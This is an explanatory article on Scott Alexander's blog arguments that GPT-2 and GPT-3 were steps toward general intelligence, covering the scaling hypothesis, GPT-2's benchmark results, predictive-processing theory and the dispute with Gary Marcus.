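# Slate Star Codex on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis, and the dispute with Gary Marcus

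## Next-word prediction, GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

Between 2019 and 2025, the American blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in public about what would happen if companies kept making language models larger. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Alexander saw OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as steps toward general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform many different tasks without being designed for each. Marcus replied that making the models larger would not give them meaning or reasoning. The dispute included blog posts, informal tests and a three-year bet that Alexander made about image-generating programs.

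### From one word to an essay

Given the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on the", a language model returns a probability for every word that could come next. To use invented numbers, it might assign 55% to "stove", 15% to "table", 12% to "hob" and 8% to "counter", leaving 10% for the rest of the vocabulary. People do something similar without noticing. Alexander's example, in the Slate Star Codex post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, is "I have a little", after which a reader half expects "sister" or "problem" and considers most other words unlikely.

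To write text, the program picks one word from the list, say "stove", adds it to the sentence, and makes a new prediction from the longer version. The new list might put "and" at 30% and a full stop at 25%. The program repeats these steps for as long as the user likes, with no separate stage for outlining or revising. Even so, given a homework assignment on the causes of the US Civil War, GPT-2 continued with several paragraphs like a student essay. The essay wandered, and one sentence listed the battlefields of "Gettysburg and Antietam and Gettysberg", but it stayed roughly on the subject of the war.

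The arithmetic behind this is short. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-2, treat the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

In the kettle example, the chance that the sentence continues "stove and" is 0.55 × 0.30, or 16.5%. Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words, but "word" is close enough for most purposes here. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

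### Parameters, training data and computing power

The probabilities are computed by a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. The parameters start out more or less random, so an untrained model's predictions are useless.

Training corrects the model's predictions using a large body of existing text. At each point in the text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the word the author used. Suppose that word was "hob", to which the model gave a probability of 12%. The standard measure of error is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability, which here is about 3.1 bits. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make "hob" more likely. If the model later gives "hob" 20% in the same place, the error falls to 2.3 bits. Training repeats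 this over an enormous number of words, and the average remaining error, called the loss, measures how well the model predicts.

Researchers often measure the computing power used in training, meaning the total amount of arithmetic, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a full day. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

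Radford and colleagues reasoned that practice at guessing words could teach a program other skills because ordinary web text is full of tasks that people perform in passing. In one sentence from their data, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and remarks that the French "parfum" is somewhat better. A model that assigns a high probability to "parfum" at that point has, in a small way, translated a word. They speculated that a model with enough capacity would begin to learn such tasks because doing so improves its predictions, even though nobody had labelled them.

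### Two ways to give a model a task

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on narrower data, which changes its parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each task. Fine-tuned models did well on standard tests, but every new task needed a new set of examples, and a high score could exaggerate a model's real ability if the examples contained accidental clues to the answers.

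Few-shot prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user places a few worked examples in the input, and the model continues the pattern. For example, an input might hold three English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fourth English word. The most probable continuation is the missing French word. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the text GPT-3 can process at once. They also ran the same tests with one example and with only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

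This difference affects how to interpret the later tests, because a model's answer depends partly on how the person set up the input. A silly answer to a bare question doesn't show how the same model would answer after a few examples.

### The sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, which Wikipedia's *GPT 2* lists as the release date. The researchers gathered its training data from web pages linked on Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users, as a rough filter for quality. They removed Wikipedia pages because many test sets draw on Wikipedia, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret. That left slightly over 8 million documents. They trained four models on this text, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2.

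GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. The table's figures for training text come from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which records a discussion among researchers and describes the two models as functionally similar.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
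| Training text | 40 gigabytes | 570 gigabytes |
| Layers in the network | 48 | 96 |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained on about 14 times as much text. Brown and colleagues describe their method as a fairly straightforward enlargement of the earlier one. In *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020) on Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that GPT-3 had no revolutionary advance over GPT-2 and that "It's just much bigger."

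GPT-2 and GPT-3 became so important to the argument because they share a design but GPT-3 is a hundred times larger, so comparing them suggests what size does. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on more varied text and for longer, however, so nobody can attribute the difference in ability to parameter count alone. Better evidence comes from the seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, that Brown and colleagues trained for comparison with GPT-3. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size. The advantage of giving examples over giving only an instruction often grew with size too, which suggests that larger models make better use of the text in their prompt.

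### Weak and strong forms of the scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is a claim about where this trend leads, and people have meant at least two things by it.

The weak form of the scaling hypothesis is that models with more parameters, text and computing power will keep getting better at prediction and at tests, well beyond the largest model yet built. The strong form is that increasing these three things, with little change in design, is enough to reach general intelligence or get most of the way there.

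GPT-2 and GPT-3 supported the weak form. Radford and colleagues reported that performance rose log-linearly with model size, which means that each multiplication of size by the same factor added about the same amount to the score. Several of the researchers quoted in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* expected the improvement to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. But both optimists and sceptics can find support in a log-linear trend. If a tenfold increase in size lifts a test score from 40 to 50, and another tenfold increase lifts it to 60, an optimist can point to steady progress with no sign of stopping, while a sceptic can point out that the second ten points needed a model ten times larger than the first ten did. They disagree about returns to scale, which is how much a model improves for a given increase in size, data or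 computing power.

The strong form follows from the weak one only if every essential part of intelligence improves with scale. Scores on existing tests can't establish that, since they measure only what the test writers thought to include. Brown and colleagues listed tasks on which GPT-3 still struggled even when given examples in its input, including natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another) and some reading comprehension tests. Believers in the strong form can attribute such failures to the model still being too small, while critics can treat them as signs that it lacks something more scaling won't provide.

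Much of the dispute between Alexander and Marcus depends on whether they mean the weak or the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. A larger model that answers a question its predecessor failed is good evidence for the weak form. It is relevant to the strong form only to the extent that the question tested something a critic had said size could not deliver. A list of mistakes by today's model is almost no evidence against the weak form, which does not depend on today's model being good. The strong form is hard to test because its defenders can always ask for one more increase in size, so a test requires a prediction with a date and threshold set in advance.

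Gwern's essay uses the same two labels with somewhat different meanings. His strong hypothesis is close to the one here, but he adds the condition that researchers must first find a design that scales well. His "weak scaling hypothesis", which he attributes to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, imitating the parts of a mammalian brain, and can then enlarge each piece. Someone could reject that research plan and still accept that bigger language models keep improving, which is all that "weak" means below.

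### The people and the two blogs

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, writes under his first and middle names. He said in his GPT-3 post that he was no expert on the subject. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the idea that neural networks trained on enough data will come to understand language. Gwern Branwen, a writer, trained GPT-2 to produce poems and folk tunes and became one of the most committed public defenders of scaling. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist ran a Tumblr account whose posts came from a copy of GPT-2 trained on nostalgebraist's own writing. Nostalgebraist disagreed sharply with Gwern about what GPT-3 implied.

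Alexander started Slate Star Codex in 2013. On June 23, 2020, less than two weeks after his post on GPT-3, he took the blog down, saying that a *New York Times* reporter intended to publish his full name. He restored the old posts the following month with comments turned off. He later left his job, made arrangements that let him reveal his name himself, and on January 21, 2021 launched a successor, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack. The 2019 and 2020 posts therefore appeared on the first blog and those from 2022 on appeared on the second, which had the same author and much of the same readership.

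### Timeline, 2019 to 2025

The exact dates for 2022 and 2025 come from the *Gary Marcus* and *GPT-2* entries in Scene Wiki, an online index of the Astral Codex Ten archive.

- **February 2019:** Alexander publishes *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* in the week after GPT-2's release.
- **February 2019, a day later:** Alexander publishes *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, which the SSC Podcast (2019) releases as audio on February 21.
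- **January 2020:** Marcus publishes his essay on GPT-2, The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*.
- **First half of 2020:** Alexander reports on a match against GPT-2 in Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*.
- **June 10, 2020:** Alexander publishes *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post*.
- **2020, after GPT-3's release:** Gwern publishes *The Scaling Hypothesis*.
- **June 7, 2022:** Alexander publishes *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*.
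- **2022, after the bet post:** Alexander continues the exchange on Astral Codex Ten with *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*.
- **2022, about three months into the bet:** Alexander publishes *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*.
- **July 8, 2025:** Alexander publishes his post on the settlement of the bet.

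## The February 2019 case for GPT-2 as a step toward general intelligence

After Alexander's first post on GPT-2 likened its stories to dreams, a machine learning researcher wrote to him to object. The researcher said GPT-2 was still a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet and returned an unappetizing slurry of it on request. Alexander replied the next day with *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence* (2019). He accepted the description but thought it applied to people too.

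### The argument step by step

Alexander's reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to do one thing, which was to predict text.
2. GPT-2 nevertheless picked up other skills that nobody set out to teach it.
3. Learning many skills without a separate design for each is what makes an intelligence general.
4. A more powerful system of the same kind should therefore learn more skills, including ones that GPT-2 lacks.

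The claim about training describes how OpenAI built GPT-2, while tests can check the claim about other skills. Alexander called these skills "faculties" and gave the examples of counting from one to five, matching a word to its acronym and writing poetry. He thought reason was also a faculty, which AI systems did not have yet but could learn.

GPT-2's ability to count to five was exciting because of the claim that the program was a step toward general intelligence. Radford and colleagues described the single-task systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Researchers had tried training one network on many tasks at once, but the two most ambitious attempts covered only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and training goal. Radford and colleagues doubted that people could create datasets fast enough to reach generality that way. A program that learned tasks as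 a by-product of reading would not need people to create those datasets.

GPT-2 acquired several skills from one training run, which is a good part, but not all, of what people mean by general intelligence. Its parameters stop changing when training ends, so it can't get better at a new job through practice, as a new employee would. Examples in the prompt may help, but only while they remain there.

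The last claim is a forecast, and it needs the most support. Alexander called GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence in his title, and he didn't claim that it was already a general intelligence. In the earlier Slate Star Codex post he had called it "far inferior to a human", and in his reply to the researcher he said he was trying to play down humans, not to play up GPT-2. Evidence against him would therefore have to come from larger models of the same kind that stopped gaining skills, or from some part of human thought that prediction can't produce.

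### The scale of plagiarists

To play down human abilities, Alexander described a series of increasingly careful plagiarists. The first copies "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" word for word. The second changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo", and the third rebuilds the whole sentence. The last keeps only the concept and can put it into any words, which nobody calls plagiarism.

Alexander argued that copying turns into understanding by degrees. If he was right, GPT-2 might understand something even if it only recombines what it has read, because a good student also recombines what she has read. He thought GPT-2 wrote a fantasy battle by reducing many human-written battles to a general idea of one, then building a new scene from that idea. Drawing on a theory of the brain as a prediction machine, he believed people do the same thing with more powerful brains.

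One sample suggests how far up this scale GPT-2 had got. OpenAI gave it a sentence in which Legolas and Gimli, from *The Lord of the Rings*, advance on some orcs. GPT-2 added Aragorn and Gandalf to the story and followed the fighting with solemn speeches about remembering the day. But it also introduced a second ring, and it described Gimli both as being in the thick of the battle and as having taken no part in it. GPT-2 had learned the characters and the conventions of the genre, but it could not keep track of a fight.

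Alexander expected readers to reply that people have original ideas. He answered that most fantasy novels copy Tolkien or *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and that Tolkien himself blended history, experience and older literature. He also argued that scientists find patterns in reality that nobody has seen before, so Einstein was a very good pattern-recognizer. Einstein is a harder case for Alexander than Tolkien is, because physicists can check a pattern against measurements and take new ones, whereas GPT-2 had only what other people had written.

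There may well be intermediate stages between copying and understanding, but their existence doesn't show that training on prediction will carry a model through them. Rewording a sentence is also a poor test of whether someone fully understands it. A student who understands the sentence about mitochondria can also work out what would happen to a muscle whose mitochondria stopped working, even if her textbook never mentions it.

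*Against LLM Reductionism*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Alexander's reply and points out that people mean different things when they call a model "just" a pattern matcher. Some mean that it memorises, others that it never infers abstract rules or can't make plans. Replying that humans match patterns too answers none of these charges, since humans do infer rules and make plans.

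The same essay describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After much more training it got new sums right too, and the researchers found that it had learned a general method that converts addition into rotation around a circle. So training can take a network from verbatim copying to something like a grasp of the rule, at least for this kind of arithmetic. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-2 had done anything similar for battles or cells.

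### A thought experiment about a proof

Alexander applied the idea to an extreme case, P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that, roughly, some problems have answers a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. He imagined a pattern-matching program with nearly unlimited text and computing power. The text includes many proofs, so the program becomes extremely good at predicting the next step of a proof. Alexander thought the simplest model able to do this would probably have the same structure as mathematics itself, or as the brains of mathematicians. Someone then types in "P != NP" and the program predicts one step after another until it has a proof. He argued that the program would still be a pattern matcher, and that pattern matching at that level is what intelligence is.

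But a likely continuation is not always a correct one. Amateurs and professionals have published many failed proofs of P ≠ NP, so a program that predicts human writing might continue the prompt with another failed proof, very skilfully written. The user would need a prompt that made a correct proof the most probable text. Perhaps a good enough model would make that possible, but the thought experiment does not cover this.

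The unlimited resources in Alexander's thought experiment are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a forecast. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, Nostalgebraist later listed the assumptions behind optimism about scaling and distinguished two of them. The first is that a perfect predictor of text would have a large fraction of all human abilities, which is plausible because it would have to continue an advanced mathematics textbook, or both sides of an argument between leading economists. The second is that falling prediction error makes models smarter fast enough to matter. The thought experiment supports the first assumption but has no bearing on the second, which determines what a model ten or a hundred times the size of GPT-2 could do.

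### How well GPT-2 performed its untaught skills

In the OpenAI paper, Radford and colleagues measured several of GPT-2's skills on standard tests without changing its parameters, a setting they called "zero-shot". The name is a little misleading, because their prompts for translation and question answering included example pairs, which is few-shot prompting as explained earlier. The table gives GPT-2's scores beside a weak and a strong comparison for each task.

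| Task | GPT-2 | Weak comparison | Strong comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (CoQA test, F1) | 55 | 3 of 4 baseline systems scored 55 or less | People: 89 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | Several systems trained without paired translations scored less | Best system of that kind: 33.5 |
| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 21.40 | Three random sentences from the article: 20.98 | Best system: 32.75 |
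| Factual questions (exact answers) | 4.1% | Most common answer for each type of question: 1.0% | Systems that look up documents: 30–50% |

All three scores in brackets give partial credit for overlap with a human answer. For F1, suppose the reference answer is "old red barn" and the model answers "red barn". Both of its words are right, but it gave only two of the three, so F1 is 2 × (1 × ⅔) ÷ (1 + ⅔), or 80 out of 100. BLEU and ROUGE compare words and short phrases in a similar way for translations and summaries.

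Reading comprehension was GPT-2's best result of the four. The model received a document, a conversation about it and a final "A:", and continued with an answer. The baseline systems had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs made for the test, while GPT-2 had trained on none. But a specially trained system based on Google's BERT was already approaching the human score. Radford and colleagues also found that GPT-2 often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

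The French result surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes that remained, or one part in 4,000. GPT-2 did much worse from English to French, scoring 5, slightly below a program that swaps each word for its equivalent in an automatically built dictionary. Radford and colleagues attributed the better French-to-English score to GPT-2's strength in English, which suggests that part of what looked like translation was skill at producing plausible English sentences.

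To get summaries, OpenAI's researchers typed "TL;DR:" after a news article and kept the first three sentences GPT-2 wrote next. People online often put this label, short for "too long; didn't read", before a short summary. Without it, the score fell by more than 6 points, so GPT-2 did respond to the request, but it wasn't good at summarizing. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored nearly as well, and the article's first three sentences scored higher, at 31.55. GPT-2 also mixed up details, such as the number of cars in a crash.

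GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly. It named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, but gave California as the largest US state by area and Montana as the state on Montana's western border. Its probabilities carried some information, since it got 63.1% right among the 1% of questions on which it was most confident. Its overall score is still poor, but it looks less bad next to that of Alec Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia. He tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right, or 17 counting three that he felt he should have known.

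Alexander was therefore right that GPT-2 had picked up untaught skills, though most of them were weak. Radford and colleagues called its summaries "rudimentary" by the usual measures and wrote that its performance without task-specific training was far from usable in practice. GPT-2 did far better at predicting text, which OpenAI had trained it to do. It beat the previous best results on 7 of 8 text-prediction datasets without training on any of them.

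### How the scores changed with model size

Alexander's forecast depends less on these scores than on how they changed as the models grew. Radford and colleagues reported a log-linear trend across their four models, meaning that a score is roughly a + b × log₁₀(N), where N is the number of parameters and b is the points gained each time N grows tenfold.

The LAMBADA test shows how close the results came to that rule. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, which people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess. Alexander had recommended this part of the paper to his readers as the most direct sign that GPT-2 takes a whole text into account. The right-hand column below converts the published accuracies into points gained per doubling of model size.

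| Parameters | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 45.99% | |
| 345 million | 55.48% | 6.1 |
| 762 million | 60.12% | 4.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.24% | 3.1 |

If the trend were perfectly log-linear, the right-hand column would stay the same from row to row, but it halves, so returns to scale on this test were already falling. That may be partly because accuracy can't go above 100% and models solve the easiest passages first. The published trend is an average across tasks, which the researchers called noisy. On one part of the Children's Book Test, where the model picks a missing common noun from ten choices, the largest model did very slightly worse than the next largest.

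Factual questions give Alexander better evidence, because his forecast depends on larger models gaining abilities that smaller ones hardly show. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest model, which did no better than always giving the most common answer for each type of question. Anyone who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that it lacked the skill entirely.

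The results also suggested that GPT-2 had not reached a limit. All four models still underfitted their training text, meaning they had not captured all the patterns in it, and their predictions on unseen text were still improving with more training. A bigger model would very probably do better. But the largest model was only thirteen times the size of the smallest, and a trend over that range is weak evidence for any claim about general intelligence.

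### Did the training text teach GPT-2 these tasks?

A critic can argue that GPT-2 was taught its skills, because its training text contained many examples of people performing the tasks, as in the "parfum" sentence. Radford and colleagues would accept much of this, since their method relied on such demonstrations.

A more damaging version of the objection is contamination, meaning that the training text contained the test questions or their answers. Radford and colleagues searched the training text for every run of eight words in several test sets. On average, 3.2% of the runs appeared there, compared with 5.9% in the test sets' own official training data. The reading test's questions came out after OpenAI's cut-off date for web links, so GPT-2 could not have seen them. Some of the test's news articles did appear in the training text, which raised the overall score by a point at most. Dropping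 every overlapping passage from LAMBADA lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-2's training text contained answers to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, a reader has to use common sense to see that "it" is the trophy. GPT-2 got 70.70% right, 7 points above the previous best, and only one of the sentences appeared in the training text in a way that gave away the answer. The checks searched for exact wording, so they would miss paraphrases, but they make it unlikely that GPT-2 got its scores mainly by reciting stored answers.

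GPT-2 did learn by imitation, and that part of the objection stands. Alexander can accept it, because he thinks people learn by imitation too. "Untaught" in his argument only has to mean that no engineer chose the task or prepared lessons for it, which is true. But the objection does narrow his forecast. If GPT-2's skills came from demonstrations in its training text, a larger model should get better at whatever people often demonstrate in writing. There is less reason to expect progress on things that people rarely write down, or that nobody has done, such as proving P ≠ NP.

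### Would weak skills grow into strong ones?

A program that summarises slightly better than chance might become a mediocre summariser and then stop improving. Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) gave a reason to suspect that readers were already overrating GPT-2. She read closely through the most famous sample, a news story about talking unicorns that OpenAI had obtained after ten tries. The animals in the story are named after their distinctive horn but have four horns, and the story later suggests that unicorns came into being when a human met a unicorn. A reader who skims will miss both mistakes. Readers who judge by fluency can therefore mistake what are mainly gains in fluency for gains in intelligence.

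Another critic doubted that the next advance would come from a system like GPT-2. *GPT-2: what does it mean?* (2019), a post on the Interweave Consulting blog, summed up Alexander's thesis as saying that all intelligence is predictive modelling, so developing systems like GPT-2 further would lead to general intelligence. The blogger expected AI systems to become more like brains, with a differently designed network for each kind of task. He also thought that only a social actor with interests could produce writing that really affects human affairs, and GPT-2 had no interests.

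The contradictions Constantin pointed out are the sort of error Alexander had already noticed in the orc battle, where he called the details "a mess". His side can also point to the trend on the paper's tests, which score answers for correctness rather than fluency. Larger models usually did better on these tests with no change in design. The trend continued with GPT-3, so the 2019 forecast was right about at least the next model.

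The trend can't show whether reason would emerge the way counting and matching acronyms did. Alexander argued by analogy that since some abilities had emerged from prediction without a teacher, the rest could as well. With that argument, he moved from the weak form of the scaling hypothesis to the strong one. Marcus took up the question in January 2020, in an essay for The Gradient that used GPT-2 to test whether learning from experience is enough to produce intelligence.

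## The brain as a prediction machine and why it made bigger models look promising

Alexander thought reasoning could develop from prediction partly because of a theory in neuroscience called predictive processing, or predictive coding. He believed, as the theory holds, that human brains work largely by predicting their next sensory input. If people got their general intelligence that way, then a program trained to predict text might be a weak version of the same kind of machine, and a larger program might be a better one.

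Alexander had explained the theory in *Book Review* (2017), a post about *Surfing Uncertainty* by the philosopher Andy Clark. Alexander thought neuroscientists had found a unifying theory of the brain that ranked with Darwin's and Einstein's work.

### How predictive processing works

Suppose a woman reaches for a mug in a dim kitchen. From memory, her brain predicts that the mug is 50 centimetres away, but her eyes suggest 60. The 10-centimetre difference is the prediction error. How far she should revise her estimate depends on how reliable each source is, which neuroscientists call its precision. In the simplest version of the calculation:

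new estimate = prediction + k × (sensation − prediction)

Here k is the precision of the senses divided by the combined precision of the senses and the prediction. If both are equally reliable, k is ½ and the new estimate is 55 centimetres. If the room is so dark that her memory is four times as precise as her eyes, k is ⅕ and the estimate moves only to 52. In bright light it might move to 58.

According to the theory, the brain makes such corrections at many levels at once. In Alexander's example, someone sees a man in a blue uniform and guesses that he is a policeman. The brain uses that guess to predict which objects should be in the scene, then which edges they should have, and then what light should reach the eyes. Signals from the eyes travel in the opposite direction, and each level compares the signal from below with the prediction from above.

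If the prediction and the signal roughly agree, the level passes nothing on. If a weak signal contradicts a confident prediction, the level may change the signal to fit, which is why many people read "PARIS IN THE THE SPRINGTIME" without noticing the second "the". If a strong signal contradicts the prediction, the level sends an error upwards and the higher levels revise the prediction. Supporters of the theory call perception "controlled hallucination" because people see their own predictions after the senses have corrected them.

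The same errors drive learning. *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming* (Hobson, Hong and Friston, 2014) separates inference, which is working out what is happening now, from learning, which improves later predictions. Inference changes the activity of brain cells within hundreds of milliseconds, while learning changes the connections between them over minutes to hours.

This account of learning did the most to make larger models look promising. In *Book Review*, Alexander explained that a brain can learn without a teacher by keeping whatever models predict its senses well and discarding the rest. It might learn that sights and sounds come from the same world, for instance, by seeing someone smash a stereo just as the music stops. He mentioned a 2003 test in which people who had gained sight after being blind did not automatically connect how an object looked with how it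 felt. If one general procedure can learn that much, engineers may not have to design each mental faculty separately.

Clark also applied the theory to movement. To raise an arm, the brain strongly predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and the muscles move the arm until the feeling matches the prediction.

Alexander admitted at the end of his review that he had only partly understood the book. Another review, *[Book Review] Surfing Uncertainty* on the forum LessWrong, objects that Clark never defines prediction error in measurable terms at the level of neurons. Hobson and colleagues suggest that cells in the upper layers of the cortex carry errors and deeper cells carry predictions, but they describe the large body of evidence for predictive coding in the brain as circumstantial.

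### GPT-2's stories and dreams

Alexander applied the theory to GPT-2 in the Slate Star Codex post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* His main example was the story about Legolas and Gimli, which works as genre writing but muddles its details. Gimli, who is a dwarf, reassures someone else and calls him "dwarf". Gandalf says this is the last battle in Middle-earth, and nobody mentions it again. The morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk in the same sentence, then the story jumps to Frodo finding a note on his pillow in Rivendell.

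Alexander said this was a dream sequence and that the resemblance was no coincidence. Hobson and colleagues propose that the brain uses a model of the world to predict its sensations. While a person is awake, errors in those predictions keep correcting the model. During a dream, the model keeps generating scenes without correction from the senses. After its prompt, GPT-2 likewise continues from its own output, with nothing outside the text to check it against.

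This explains why dreams and GPT-2 stories can drift away from reality, but not why they drift into nonsense. Alexander pointed out that he would never meet Aragorn and find that Aragorn was also his high-school maths teacher, so a good prediction machine shouldn't produce that scene. He offered three possible explanations, but said he was getting into neuroscience and machine learning that he didn't really understand.

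The first came from Hobson and colleagues, who think dreams simplify the brain's model. They score a model by its accuracy minus its complexity, so a model does well if it predicts accurately without too many adjustable parts. Learning during the day makes the brain's model more complicated, and Alexander cited studies suggesting that connections between brain cells get 20% stronger by evening. During sleep, the brain runs invented scenes, prunes redundant connections, and adjusts others until the levels of the model are consistent with each other.

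Alexander said he didn't understand this argument at all. A model in which the world is "a uniform gray void" is very simple, he wrote, and its only flaw is that it doesn't match the data. Hobson and colleagues have a partial answer, because the brain starts each night with a model already fitted to the day's experience, and the next day's errors can repair any damage. But they also describe the sleeping brain as free to ignore accuracy, so his complaint is reasonable. Their account would explain human dreams but not GPT-2's stories, because OpenAI did not have GPT-2 simplify itself by inventing scenes.

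The second explanation came from machine learning researchers, who told Alexander about Boltzmann machines and the wake-sleep algorithm, in which a network has to generate imaginary data as one step of its training. Hobson and colleagues also cite the wake-sleep algorithm as an example of the kind of simplification they mean, so the two explanations are closer than they look in Alexander's post. Both explanations also have the same weakness when applied to GPT-2, which learned from real text and only wrote its own afterwards.

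Alexander himself suggested that "maybe this is just what bad prediction machines sound like." Keeping characters and settings consistent might be the hardest part of prediction, and so the first to fail when a brain runs at low power. He imagined a sleeping brain running at 5% of its capacity and producing stories about as good as those of the best AI of 2019. This explanation would favour bigger models, because if GPT-2's stories were muddled for lack of capacity, more capacity should make them less muddled.

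However, brain scans don't fit well with the idea that the dreaming brain runs on low power. Hobson and colleagues report that several regions are more active during REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, than during waking. The scans also show reduced activity in part of the frontal cortex, which would fit a dreamer's poor reasoning and lack of self-awareness. Dreams may therefore be muddled because one system is mostly off. If GPT-2 lacked an equivalent system, making it larger would help only if training produced one.

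The missing senses can't be the whole problem either. A novelist can't see the battle she is describing, but she can remember which characters took part. Although she has other advantages over GPT-2, such as notes and second drafts, her example suggests that a program could write a consistent story without being able to see.

### From the brain to bigger models

The dream post and the next day's post on general intelligence together imply an argument for scaling. The brain becomes intelligent by learning to predict, and GPT-2 also learns to predict, but with far fewer resources. Giving a program like GPT-2 more resources should therefore make its results more brainlike. Each part of this argument needs some qualification.

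Alexander himself wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say prediction is all the brain does. Even understanding a sentence probably involves more than prediction. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* endorses the view that people both anticipate a word and fit it into the sentence after hearing it.

The claim that GPT-2 "works the same way" conflates prediction as a training goal with prediction as a mechanism. A system with prediction as its training goal changes its connections or parameters to reduce its errors, which is a fair description of GPT-2, and of the brain if the theory is right. Predictive processing also requires a mechanism in which high levels send predictions down and low levels send errors back while a person looks or listens. GPT-2 has no such exchange. Text passes through its layers in one direction,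 and the last layer produces the prediction. When a user types a surprising word, the word affects GPT-2's later predictions, but no error signal travels back to correct its earlier layers.

The brain and GPT-2 also predict different things. Alexander's example of a useful concept was "bird". Someone who hears chirping can use it to predict that a winged animal is nearby, and that the chirping will stop if she shoots the animal with an arrow. She can test that last prediction by shooting, but GPT-2 can't test what it has read about birds.

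Predicting text can require knowledge of the world that the text describes. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a transcript in which a physics student questions a professor. Predicting the professor's answer well requires some knowledge of physics. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point with medical notes about a bat farmer who has a cough. A weak model predicts "fever" because that word often appears with "cough", while a much better one would need a theory of the disease. Such a program would have a world model, an internal representation of things and their relations that it can use to predict or reason.

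Like Alexander's thought experiment about P ≠ NP, these examples don't show how much larger a model must be before it stops relying on the association between "cough" and "fever". The comparison with the brain can't show this either. It made scaling look worth trying, but researchers had to train larger models to find out how quickly scaling would improve results.

### Comparing GPT-2 with recordings of the brain

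When Alexander wrote in 2019, he had no direct evidence that brains and language models process words alike. Neuroscientists soon began looking for such evidence, often using GPT-2.

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) began by comparing GPT-2's guesses with people's. The researchers asked volunteers to guess each word of a 30-minute podcast story from the words before it, and collected 50 guesses for each of about 5,100 words. On average, 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The same words tended to be easy or hard to predict for both people and GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). The most common human guess was the same as GPT-2's for 49.1% of the words. When the researchers gave GPT-2 only the last two words, the correlation dropped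 to 0.46, so the match depended on longer context.

They then played the story to nine people with epilepsy who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. The 1,339 electrodes recorded activity while the patients simply listened. For each electrode, Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model that predicted the signal from a list of numbers representing each word, then tested it on words they hadn't used to fit it.

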